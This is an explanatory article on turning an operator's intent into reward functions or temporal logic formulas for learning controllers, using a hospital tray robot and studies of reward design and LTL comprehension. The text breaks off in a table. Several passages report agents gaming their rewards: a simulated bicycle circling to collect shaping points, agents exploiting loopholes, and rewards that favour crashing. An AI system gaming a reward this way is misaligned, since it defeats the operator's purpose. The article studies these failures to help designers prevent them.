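# Specifying Requirements for Learning-Enabled Controllers: From Operator Intent to Reward or Formal Specification

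## What does an operator want, and what does a learning controller need to be told?

A controller is the part of a machine that sets its next action, such as how far to turn a wheel or how fast to run a motor. A learning-enabled controller learns the rule for choosing those actions from data or from long trial and error, usually in a simulator. Researchers train such controllers for cars, drones, aircraft and robots.

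Training needs a written objective, most often a reward function, which gives a number for each step of the machine's behaviour. The objective can also be a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The operator, the person who will use the machine, usually thinks in neither form, so an engineer (the designer) writes the objective on the operator's behalf. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as conveying to a machine learning system what its designers would like it to do. In a hospital, though, the wishes that matter are mostly the operator's, and the designer learns of them second-hand.

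A nurse might tell a hospital delivery robot, "Take the tray to the ward within two minutes, don't spill, and keep clear of people." Another nurse would understand this at once, but a training algorithm cannot use it until someone has turned it into mathematics.

### States, actions and returns

The robot's state *s* at any moment consists of its position and speed, the tilt of the tray, and where people are, as far as its sensors can measure this. The robot takes an action *a*, such as a change of speed or heading, and reaches a new state. Training produces a policy, π, which assigns an action (or a set of probabilities over actions) to every state. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, τ.

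The reward function *R* gives a number for each step of the trajectory, and the return is the sum of those numbers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return as

$$G(\tau) = R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \dots + R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, s_T)$$

where *T* is the number of states in the trajectory. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step that has passed. Chance affects each run, so the training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of *G* over the trajectories that the policy generates. Control engineers more often minimise a cost than maximise a reward. The two are equivalent, since a cost is a reward multiplied by −1, and a badly designed cost does the same damage as a badly designed reward. As Knox and colleagues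 put it, even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. The measure that would match the operator's intent is the true objective, and the one that the designer actually writes down is the proxy.

### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic describes a whole trajectory at once instead of scoring it step by step. Alur, Bastani and Jayaraman, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a user should be able to write "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)" in place of numerical rewards, which take expertise to write and invite mistakes. Three temporal connectives do most of the work. (Logicians call them temporal operators, which has nothing to do with the person who uses the robot.)

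| Word | Symbol | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| always | □φ, or G φ | φ is true now and at every later moment |
| eventually | ♢φ, or F φ | φ is true now or at some later moment |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ becomes true at some moment, and φ is true at all times up to then |

Designers combine temporal operators such as □ ("always") and ♢ ("eventually") with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒). *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office robot. The formula □♢O₁ means that at every moment a visit to office 1 lies ahead, so the robot must keep returning there forever. A second clause bars the robot from the conference room whenever the room is occupied, and ♢B requires it to visit the break room at least once.

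That example is in linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses discrete steps and statements that are either true or false. To describe measured quantities and clock time, one can use signal temporal logic (STL). *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines STL's smallest statements as predicates that hold whenever a function *h* of the state is zero or more. For example, "at least one metre from the nearest person" becomes *h* = distance − 1. Each connective also carries a time window, so ♢ with the subscript [0,120] means "at some point in the next 120 seconds". Because the quantities are numerical, STL also yields a robustness value, which measures how far a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula.

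### The tray, written twice

Suppose the ward is 80 metres away along a level corridor. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulate hospital robots that drive at 54 metres a minute, and at that speed the trip takes about 90 seconds. With one-second steps, a simple reward might be

$$R = 100\cdot\text{arrive} - 0.5 - 5\cdot\text{tilted} - 5\cdot\text{close}$$

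Here *arrive* equals 1 on the step when the robot reaches the ward, *tilted* equals 1 whenever the tray leans by more than 10 degrees, and *close* equals 1 whenever a person is less than a metre away. Otherwise each is 0. The run ends on arrival. A 90-second run in which *tilted* and *close* stay at 0 has a return of 100 − 45 = 55.

The only number the nurse gave, the two-minute deadline, does not appear in the reward, and the designer chose all the numbers that do. A penalty of half a point per second replaces the deadline, so a clean run that arrives ten seconds late still has a return of 35.

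A first attempt in STL keeps the deadline:

$$\Diamond_{[0,120]}(\text{dist} \le 0.5)\ \wedge\ \Box_{[0,120]}(\text{tilt} \le 10 \wedge \text{gap} \ge 1)$$

Within 120 seconds the robot must come within half a metre of the handover point, and for the whole 120 seconds the tray must stay level and the nearest person at least a metre off. This has an awkward consequence. A robot that arrives after 90 seconds must hold everyone at a distance for another 30, including the nurse who walks up to take the tray. "Until" repairs that:

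$$(\text{tilt} \le 10 \wedge \text{gap} \ge 1)\ U_{[0,120]}\ (\text{dist} \le 0.5)$$

Both conditions now stop applying when the robot reaches the ward, so it satisfies the new formula even if it then tips the tray onto the floor. Both versions of the formula are also violated immediately if evaluation begins while the person who loaded the tray is still standing beside it.

Some of what the nurse meant is missing from the reward and from the formula alike:

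- **Speed near beds.** Neither contains any term for beds, so the robot may pass a patient's feet at full speed.
- **Doors and lifts.** The robot in *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot*, which carried drugs in a 2,000-bed Chinese hospital, could not control either. A robot like that has to wait for somebody, and neither objective covers where it should wait or whom it may ask. The two-minute limit also assumes a trip on one floor. In the simulation by Siwek and Świetlicka a lift cycle alone takes 2.2 minutes, plus a quarter of a minute per floor.
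- **A blocked corridor.** When a slow walker would not give way, the robot in the Chinese study stopped, waited, crept forward and stopped again. Turning back, going round or calling for help might suit a ward better. The reward charges the same half point a second for all of them. The formula is false after second 120 whatever the robot does next.

The staff are missing too, although hospitals normally want the robot in order to relieve them. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) notes that a robot can complete its mission without reducing anyone's workload if people must still load it, receive from it, let it through doors and rescue it. Siwek and Świetlicka measured part of this by replaying 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital. When their dispatching program chose robot missions to minimise lateness, 46% of those missions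 began while every porter was busy, compared with 18% when it chose missions at random. The program's objective included lateness but not interruptions to staff. The review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* reports that staff on an acute medical ward hardly tolerated a delivery robot that interrupted their routine.

### Derived and learned controllers

Engineers had to state requirements long before machine learning, but learning changes how they use them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the classical chain for systems such as aircraft flight control. A team identifies the hazards, writes requirements for what the system must bring about in the world, turns these into a specification of how the system will behave, and implements the specification. The team then checks that the requirements ensure safety, that the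 specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements, that the implementation matches the specification, and that any extra code does no harm. For the tray, such a team might turn "don't spill" into a limit on acceleration, calculate controller settings that respect the limit, and show that they do.

Sakano (2025), in *A Framework for Black-Box Controller Design to Automatically Satisfy Specifications*, calls this procedure deductive and machine-learned control inductive, because engineers discover a learned controller's exact requirements and performance only after they have built it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, writing from inside the aerospace industry, similarly say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that intended behaviour emerges from training and no longer from a list of "shall" statements. Nobody can trace a requirement to the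 particular network weights that fulfil it.

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error. It trains directly on the requirement, so no engineer interprets the closeness penalty, calculates a braking distance from it, or checks whether five points a second matches what the nurse meant. If the penalty is too small, the trained robot will consistently pass too close to people, and the team will not notice the error if it grades the robot by its return.

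A wrong requirement also spoils a derived controller, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about the environment to be often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole undertaking. Formal synthesis software constructs a controller directly from a temporal logic formula and guarantees that the controller satisfies it, even if the formula is mistaken. This method depends on the same translation from ordinary language. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) calls that translation a major bottleneck. But a learned controller lacks the reasoned steps from requirement to design, during which people might notice that a requirement makes no sense.

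Aviation regulators have not settled how to approve such systems. EASA, the European regulator, focuses its guidance on supervised learning from fixed datasets. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the guidance does not yet fully address reinforcement learning. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, has set a June 2027 target for a document on what its planned machine learning standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

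### Where meaning gets lost

Getting from the nurse's wish to the robot's behaviour takes three steps. The operator puts the intent into words, the designer turns the words into a formal objective, and the training algorithm turns the objective into a learned policy. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind researchers made a similar division in 2018 between the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour"). Their scheme has a single gap between wishes and blueprint. It helps to separate putting the intent into words from formalising it, because a designer who was never told about the beds cannot make up for that with mathematical skill.

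**From intent to words.** The nurse does not mention beds because a human porter would not need to be told about them. Assurance methods tend to assume that people can put what they want into words. One example is the Overarching Properties, three general properties for judging whether a system deserves approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA are considering them as a basis for approving software that existing standards cannot assure, according to *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). The properties distinguish the behaviour people desire from the written record of it and from the implementation. Daw and Holloway explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the scheme assumes stakeholders have the knowledge to express what they desire, and that an applicant must state this assumption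 but need not justify it.

**From words to a formal objective.** The designer has to find a measurable quantity for each phrase and a number for each vague word. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) turns this into a procedure in which language models play the stakeholder and the facilitator. In conversation, the models identify objectives that people may have, determine which of them the available observations can measure, and write the result as short programs. A wish with no matching measurement can't be written directly into the objective. "Don't spill" is one example, since the tray robot measures tilt and not soup.

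Choosing the numbers in a requirement is also difficult. Sakano starts from a plain requirement for an agent that drives in a racing video game: its top speed in a turn "should be kept low". The formula leaves the speed limit open, and software set it to 44.16 metres per second after examining a run by the trained agent. That number describes how fast the agent took its turns. The operator still has to judge whether it counts as "low", and Sakano's method includes frequent check-ins with operators for such judgements. Sometimes no single number suits everyone. In *Look Further* (2026), 42 people rated a delivery robot's ways of moving in residential hallways. At blind corners, no way of moving did significantly better than the others, because participants wanted different things. The one-metre gap in the tray formula is also a guess.

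**From objective to policy.** Even with a correct objective, poor training can produce a bad controller, and its behavior may look the same as if the objective were wrong. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows this on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent gains 10 points for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 for each ordinary step and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit. When Jueng changed the pit's reward to 5 points, the agent went into pits because it had not explored enough to learn that heading for the goal was better. With a discount factor of 0.95, the eight-step walk to the goal is worth 6.38, while the four-step walk to the nearest pit is worth about 4.0. If the pit's reward is 20 points, the walk to it is worth almost 17, and entering the pit is the best policy. The agent's behavior looks the same in both cases, but more exploration would change it only in the first.

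Some methods narrow the gap at this last step. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) builds rewards from an STL formula so that any policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This does not guarantee that the formula captures what the operator wants.

### Misspecification and underspecification

An objective is misspecified when its best behaviour differs from what the operator intended. The tray reward is misspecified in a corridor with people in it. Suppose a group is crossing. A robot that waits 20 seconds for them arrives after 110 seconds, with a return of 100 − 55 = 45. A robot that drives on, and spends one second within a metre of somebody, arrives after 90 seconds, with a return of 100 − 45 − 5 = 50. Because the near miss earns the higher return, better training makes it more likely. Published rewards have had worse faults.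 Of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test, seven gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked. Misspecification also makes specification gaming possible, where a controller scores well while defeating the objective's purpose.

An objective is underspecified when several behaviours satisfy it and the operator would reject some of them. The tray formula is underspecified about beds. A robot that slows down beside them and arrives after 110 seconds satisfies it, and so does one that races past and arrives after 90. Which behaviour the robot learns may depend on accidents such as the random starting weights or the layout of the simulated corridor.

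The same omission has a different effect in the reward. The reward drops by half a point for each second lost beside a bed, so the best policy never slows down, and the missing term for beds makes the reward misspecified. A designer who forgets a wish therefore cannot assume that the controller will be neutral about it, because other terms in the objective may discourage it, as a time penalty does with nearly every form of care.

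Examples can also underspecify what an operator wants. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The robot keeps the cup upright, as its teacher did, but passes uncomfortably close to a laptop. The demonstrations alone don't show whether the teacher didn't care about the laptop or just never emphasised it, so the method has the robot ask.

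## Why do people who know what they want write the wrong reward function?

The tray reward went wrong partly because nobody mentioned the beds. But people also write wrong rewards when they have forgotten nothing and know exactly how they will judge the result. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a small simulated task, told them how the agent would be scored, and asked each of them to write a reward function. For 16 of the 30 final rewards, the best policy under that reward failed to do the task properly.

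### The Hungry Thirsty task

The agent lives on a small square grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. On each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on any step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. A run lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

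This score is the true objective, and it converts directly into a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reward sparse because an untrained agent almost never earns the 1. A good policy drinks when thirsty, then walks to the food and eats until thirst returns.

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Of the 30 participants, 17 were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were research master's students and one was a postdoc. They earned $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled on a grid of 36 squares, so the researchers gave the other 18 a grid of 16.

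To judge each reward, the researchers calculated its best policy directly from the rules of the task, so an unlucky training run could not make a good reward look bad. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Eleven people had therefore written a reward that worked in one layout and failed in another. The software chose new positions for the food and water for each agent, and participants trained only a handful of agents, so some of them may never have seen the layout in which their reward failed.

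### Why the agent never eats

One participant, whom Booth and colleagues label P25, submitted these four numbers:

| State of the agent | P25's reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

P25 gave the maximum reward to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being both, as the worst. P25 also reasoned that quenching thirst matters more than satisfying hunger. Each judgement sounds sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which gives a true score of 0.

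A rough estimate shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and drinking prevents thirst, so an agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step. The table describes an agent that sets out for the food and happens to reach it before becoming thirsty.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 2.7 |
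| Eat while not thirsty (nine meals on average) | 9 | 9.0 |
| Eat once more, as thirst strikes | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | **2.65** |

An agent that spends the same 29 steps drinking earns 8.7. Most trips also earn less than this one, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%. An agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to turn back without eating, and loses about 4 points on average. Over all trips, fetching food loses about 0.08 points a step, or roughly 17 in a run of 200 steps, while drinking earns 60 in the same run. If the agent could also become thirsty at the water, on one step in ten, drinking would still earn about 0.17 a step. With the food only three steps away, fetching earns about 0.32 a step and drinking 0.30, so whether the reward fails or nearly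 works depends on where the food is.

Another participant, P23, warned that an agent given a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. That fairly describes what happens, but the plus sign is not the cause. Every run lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.3 from all four of P25's numbers would lower every policy's return by 60 and leave the best policy unchanged. Knox's lecture on reward design, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the general rule that adding a constant to the reward is harmless if all runs from a given state have the same length.

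The differences between the rewards determine which behavior scores higher. Compared with a step of drinking, a step of eating gains 0.7 and a thirsty step on the way home loses 1.3, so nine meals cannot make up for nine such steps. P25 chose −1.0 to express how bad it is to be hungry and thirsty at once, and did not consider that the agent has to pass through that state on every trip.

P23 understood the danger and still submitted a reward of −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 (in the order of the table), which fails in opposite corners. By the same estimate, a lucky nine-step trip under that reward earns only 0.45 points less than drinking, out of about 14, which nobody is likely to notice by looking at the four numbers.

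### Judging states one at a time

Booth and colleagues sorted what the 30 participants said into themes. Like P25, 83% set their numbers by ranking how good each state is. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run, or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. The researchers consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Most people choose each number to rate a single state, but the learning algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards over the run.

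Training does not seem to remove the habit. Booth and colleagues point out that Knox and Stone had earlier found it in non-experts who were giving an agent feedback as it learned.

Knox uses an even simpler example, a grid where an agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step works because the return is then the negative of the travel time. Another designer might give 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every other step. This scores each step correctly, but the return now counts steps towards the goal, and an agent can collect any number of them by repeatedly backing away and approaching again. A third version gives 0 for steps towards the goal and −1 for all others. It works unless the goal moves or the designer was mistaken about which steps lead there. Knox advises choosing rewards whose sum has a plain meaning, such as the time taken or the chance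 of winning.

### Tuning by trial and error

Designers seldom work out the sum in advance. They write a reward, train an agent, watch it, change the numbers and train again. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by this kind of trial and error. The 30 participants each tried an average of 4.1 different rewards, and half of them named a specific fault at least once before making a change. Others guessed, including P28, who set one of the four numbers to "some arbitrary small value".

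Almost all participants (97%) also added hints, such as points for not being thirsty, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain score without them.

A designer who uses trial and error to find the reward that trains best may also be fitting it to one algorithm and one group of settings. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and ranked them by the true score of the agents they produced. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the estimates, changed the ranking almost completely. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, but this comparison mixes two effects because a different discount factor can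 also change which policy is best.

The choice of algorithm mattered as much. The researchers trained agents with four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. Training on one of these rewards produced a total true score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. For both A2C and PPO, a very widely used algorithm, the best of all the rewards was the true score itself.

Booth and colleagues say that 15 out of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward functions, counting only people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. P20, for example, tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and then submitted one that scored 1,031. But the researchers counted a reward as overfitted if one of the same person's earlier attempts did much better with any of three standard algorithms, and did not use the algorithm that the person had chosen.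 Some of the 15 may therefore have picked a reward that was poor with their own algorithm too. The Q-learning experiments are better evidence that the problem exists, and the 68% is a loose estimate of how often people run into it.

The study covers a single task, and its participants, mostly students, worked on it for an hour. An engineer with months to work on it would presumably catch an agent that never eats. But few real tasks have a true score that anyone can write down in one line.

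### Do people without training do worse?

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested the common assumption that lay people find it easier to state a goal than to write a reward. Participants watched a video of a simulated robot or self-driving car, then had to specify an objective that would make it do the same thing. In the goal format, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at its destination". In the reward format, they filled in a table of points for taking an action while some fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

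In the main study, 15 people each specified three tasks, both as rewards and as goals. Of the 45 reward specifications, 47% were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. The most common mistake with goals was to include a condition that holds only partway through the task. For example, people ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts it down before the end, and so they asked for an impossible final state. A reward can include such intermediate steps.

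Rani and colleagues then ran two follow-ups. In the first, the videos showed when a fact stopped being true. In the second, which used only a navigation task, participants gave points to facts rather than to combinations of facts and actions.

| Study | People | Specifications per format | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that mark facts as they change | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
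| Points for facts, one task only | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The advantage of rewards disappeared when the videos were clearer. The scores of 73% and 67% differ by only one answer in a group of five people, so the follow-ups show only that neither format was clearly better. The main result also depends on how the answers were graded. A list of goals had to contain the right facts, while a reward counted as correct if its best policy reproduced the video, which many different tables of points can do. Four of the 21 correct rewards made other behaviour equally good.

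Writing a reward took more work than stating a goal. In the main study, people took 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 seconds to state a goal, and they rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. Goals were easier to specify for 87% of them. Rewards also took longer in both follow-ups. Another 15 people, who only had to predict behaviour from a finished specification, also preferred goals, although they were almost as accurate with rewards (91%) as with goals (93%).

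These results count against the blunt claim that lay people cannot write rewards, but they do not show that a nurse could write one for the tray robot. Five of the 15 people in the main study had taken a course in AI. The tasks had six or seven facts, no chance events and no way for the robot to get caught in a loop, so P25's mistake could hardly arise. The lay participants' 47% success rate happens to match the experts' rate in Hungry Thirsty, but the experts' task was much harder. The evidence better supports the claim that people often get rewards wrong with or without training, and that people without much training would rather not write them at all.

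### A reward for driving

Researchers who publish reward functions for self-driving cars have more than an hour to design them, but they also make mistakes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers published by 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving, and studied ten of them in detail.

Driving is harder to score than the Hungry Thirsty task because so many things matter at once. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. The groups with a stake in these include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators, and the weight each group deserves may vary by region.

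Even a single item on the list can be hard to express as a number. Progress, for example, can be measured as the share of the route that the car has covered. By that measure, a ride service that always drops its passengers halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before starting, but most commuters would choose the second. The penalties for breaking the law include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, which have no common unit. Designers usually combine the items in a weighted sum and find the weights by trial and error.

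Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that no weights are needed. Governments already do this for small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, but someone would still have to put a price on a frightening ride.

They propose eight sanity checks for finding mistakes in existing rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

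| Check | What the designer looks for | What the driving papers contained |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for how to behave, with no proof that they are harmless | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Preference order | Two runs that everyone ranks one way and the returns rank the other | Higher return for a crash than for staying parked in 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A crash rate that the reward accepts and people would not | Fault in all 9 |
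| 4. Loopholes | A bad habit of the trained controller that raises its return | A racing car that keeps to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people and have no term | Example: comfort, in a reward for progress alone |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Example: collisions and repair costs |
| 7. Trial and error | Numbers tuned until training went well | All 8 papers whose authors described the process |
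| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or when a run ends | 9 of the 10 papers studied in detail |

The second check needs only two runs and some arithmetic. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* applies the same idea to 500 runs, comparing how two rewards rank them. It finds that language models also often fail when asked directly for a reward.

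### How many crashes does a reward accept?

A reward function can rank a crash, a parked car and a successful trip correctly and still make reckless driving the best choice. In an example from Knox, a crash has a return of −50, staying parked 0 and a successful trip 10. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

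The third sanity check looks for the point at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. Let *p* be the probability of success at that point:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Knox and colleagues apply this to a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing intersections where the view is blocked. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Steps last a fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, so its return is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A car that crashes halfway has a return of −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. One that waits until the 20-second limit has a return of −1. This gives

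$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.83$$

So the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than about five crossings per crash. The path is about 20 metres long, and five crossings plus the half crossing before the crash come to about 110 metres. This means the reward favours driving even with a collision roughly every 0.11 km.

Under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, one crash every 1.02 km is acceptable. According to Knox and colleagues, that is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this reward is for short trips through places where crashes are likely and the teenagers' figure covers ordinary roads, but only a very large correction would close a 2,000-fold gap.

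A designer could raise the penalty. For the intersection reward to match the drunk teenager's crash rate, one collision in roughly 2,000 km, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 by the same formula. But an untrained car crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large it would soon learn not to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty fixed in the written objective, and either starting from a policy that already drives well or using a smaller penalty early in training and raising it to its true value as the car improves. This temporary reduction is a form of reward shaping.

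### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. It is attractive for driving because the most important feedback arrives at the end of the trip, thousands of steps after the decisions that led to it. The 13 papers that used shaping added rewards for behaviour such as staying in the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking, and keeping away from other cars. These are often good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving strangely. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, and none of the eight stated which part of its reward was the true objective and which was guidance.

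In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when rewards added to guide learning are harmless. Klassen (2016) explains the result in a lecture of the same title, using a bicycle that has to travel along a row of positions to a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it scores highest by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

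The repair is to charge for steps back whatever the designer pays for steps forward. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, which says roughly how promising the state is. In Klassen's example the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The added reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The example has no discounting, so γ is 1. A step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back now costs 2 points in total, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

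The same cancellation happens over a whole run. Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything in between drops out:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_1)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₁) is left. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This is true even if the designer chooses the potentials badly. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

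The condition about the final state is easy to overlook. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when runs have a limited length, every state in which a run can end must have a potential of zero. Suppose the tray robot's designer sets Φ to minus the number of metres left, with no discounting. The potential is −80 at the start and 0 at the ward, so a complete trip earns 80 extra points. If the designer stops each run after two minutes, a robot that is halfway there earns 40 extra points and one that never left earns none, though neither has delivered anything. Setting the potential to zero whenever time runs out gives both the same 80 points as a robot that arrives.

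Most hints people add by hand do not have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus on every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot be collected repeatedly, but it can still change which run has the highest return.

The guarantee only protects the true reward from the shaping, so it cannot repair a true reward that was already wrong. It also does not ensure faster learning, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. In theory the ideal potential is the highest return the agent can expect from each state, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent. In practice people use estimates such as the distance to the goal, which Ng, Harada and Russell found could shorten learning substantially. *Improving the Effectiveness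 of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit also depends on the agent's initial value estimates, and that adding a constant to all the potentials can increase it. The designer therefore still has to tune the potential by trial and error, though a bad choice there does less damage.

Knox recommends writing the true reward first, without hints, and then adding shaping as a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is learning to collect hints.

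## Why do people misread and miswrite temporal logic?

Temporal logic formulas have no weights to tune or rewards to add up, so nobody can make P25's mistake in one. Many researchers also believe that people can read them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes STL as succinct but still readable for humans. If so, a designer, and perhaps even an operator, could check what a controller is supposed to do by reading its specification.

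The belief that people can understand temporal logic formulas has some basis. Every symbol has a fixed meaning and most of the numbers refer to something measurable, such as a distance, while a single weight in a neural network means nothing to a reader. But in *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found hardly any evidence that this is enough. They searched for papers published from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with being interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25 that claimed people could understand the specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none had tested whether anyone besides the authors could interpret the formulas.

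### Reading, writing and judging a run

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began testing people after two of them attended a talk about LTL in robot planning. The speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

They set three tasks. People translated a formula into English, translated an English sentence into a formula, or decided whether a given run satisfied a formula. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The study had four rounds:

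- In 2020, 90 students on a logic course at a US university wrote questions for one another, which brought up difficulties that experts might have overlooked.
- In 2021, 57 students on the same course answered 19 questions based on the most revealing ones.
- Later that year, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, most of them in formal methods, answered nine questions each.
- In 2022, 11 more students answered 19 questions while explaining their reasoning aloud, so that the researchers could tell slips from real misunderstandings.

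Judging a single run was the easiest task. In the last three rounds, 82 of 728 answers to it (11%) showed a misconception. Participants did worse on the translations, especially those into logic. In the follow-up *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found the same order of difficulty in other groups. The table combines both studies.

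| Group | People | Wrong English translations | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| US logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
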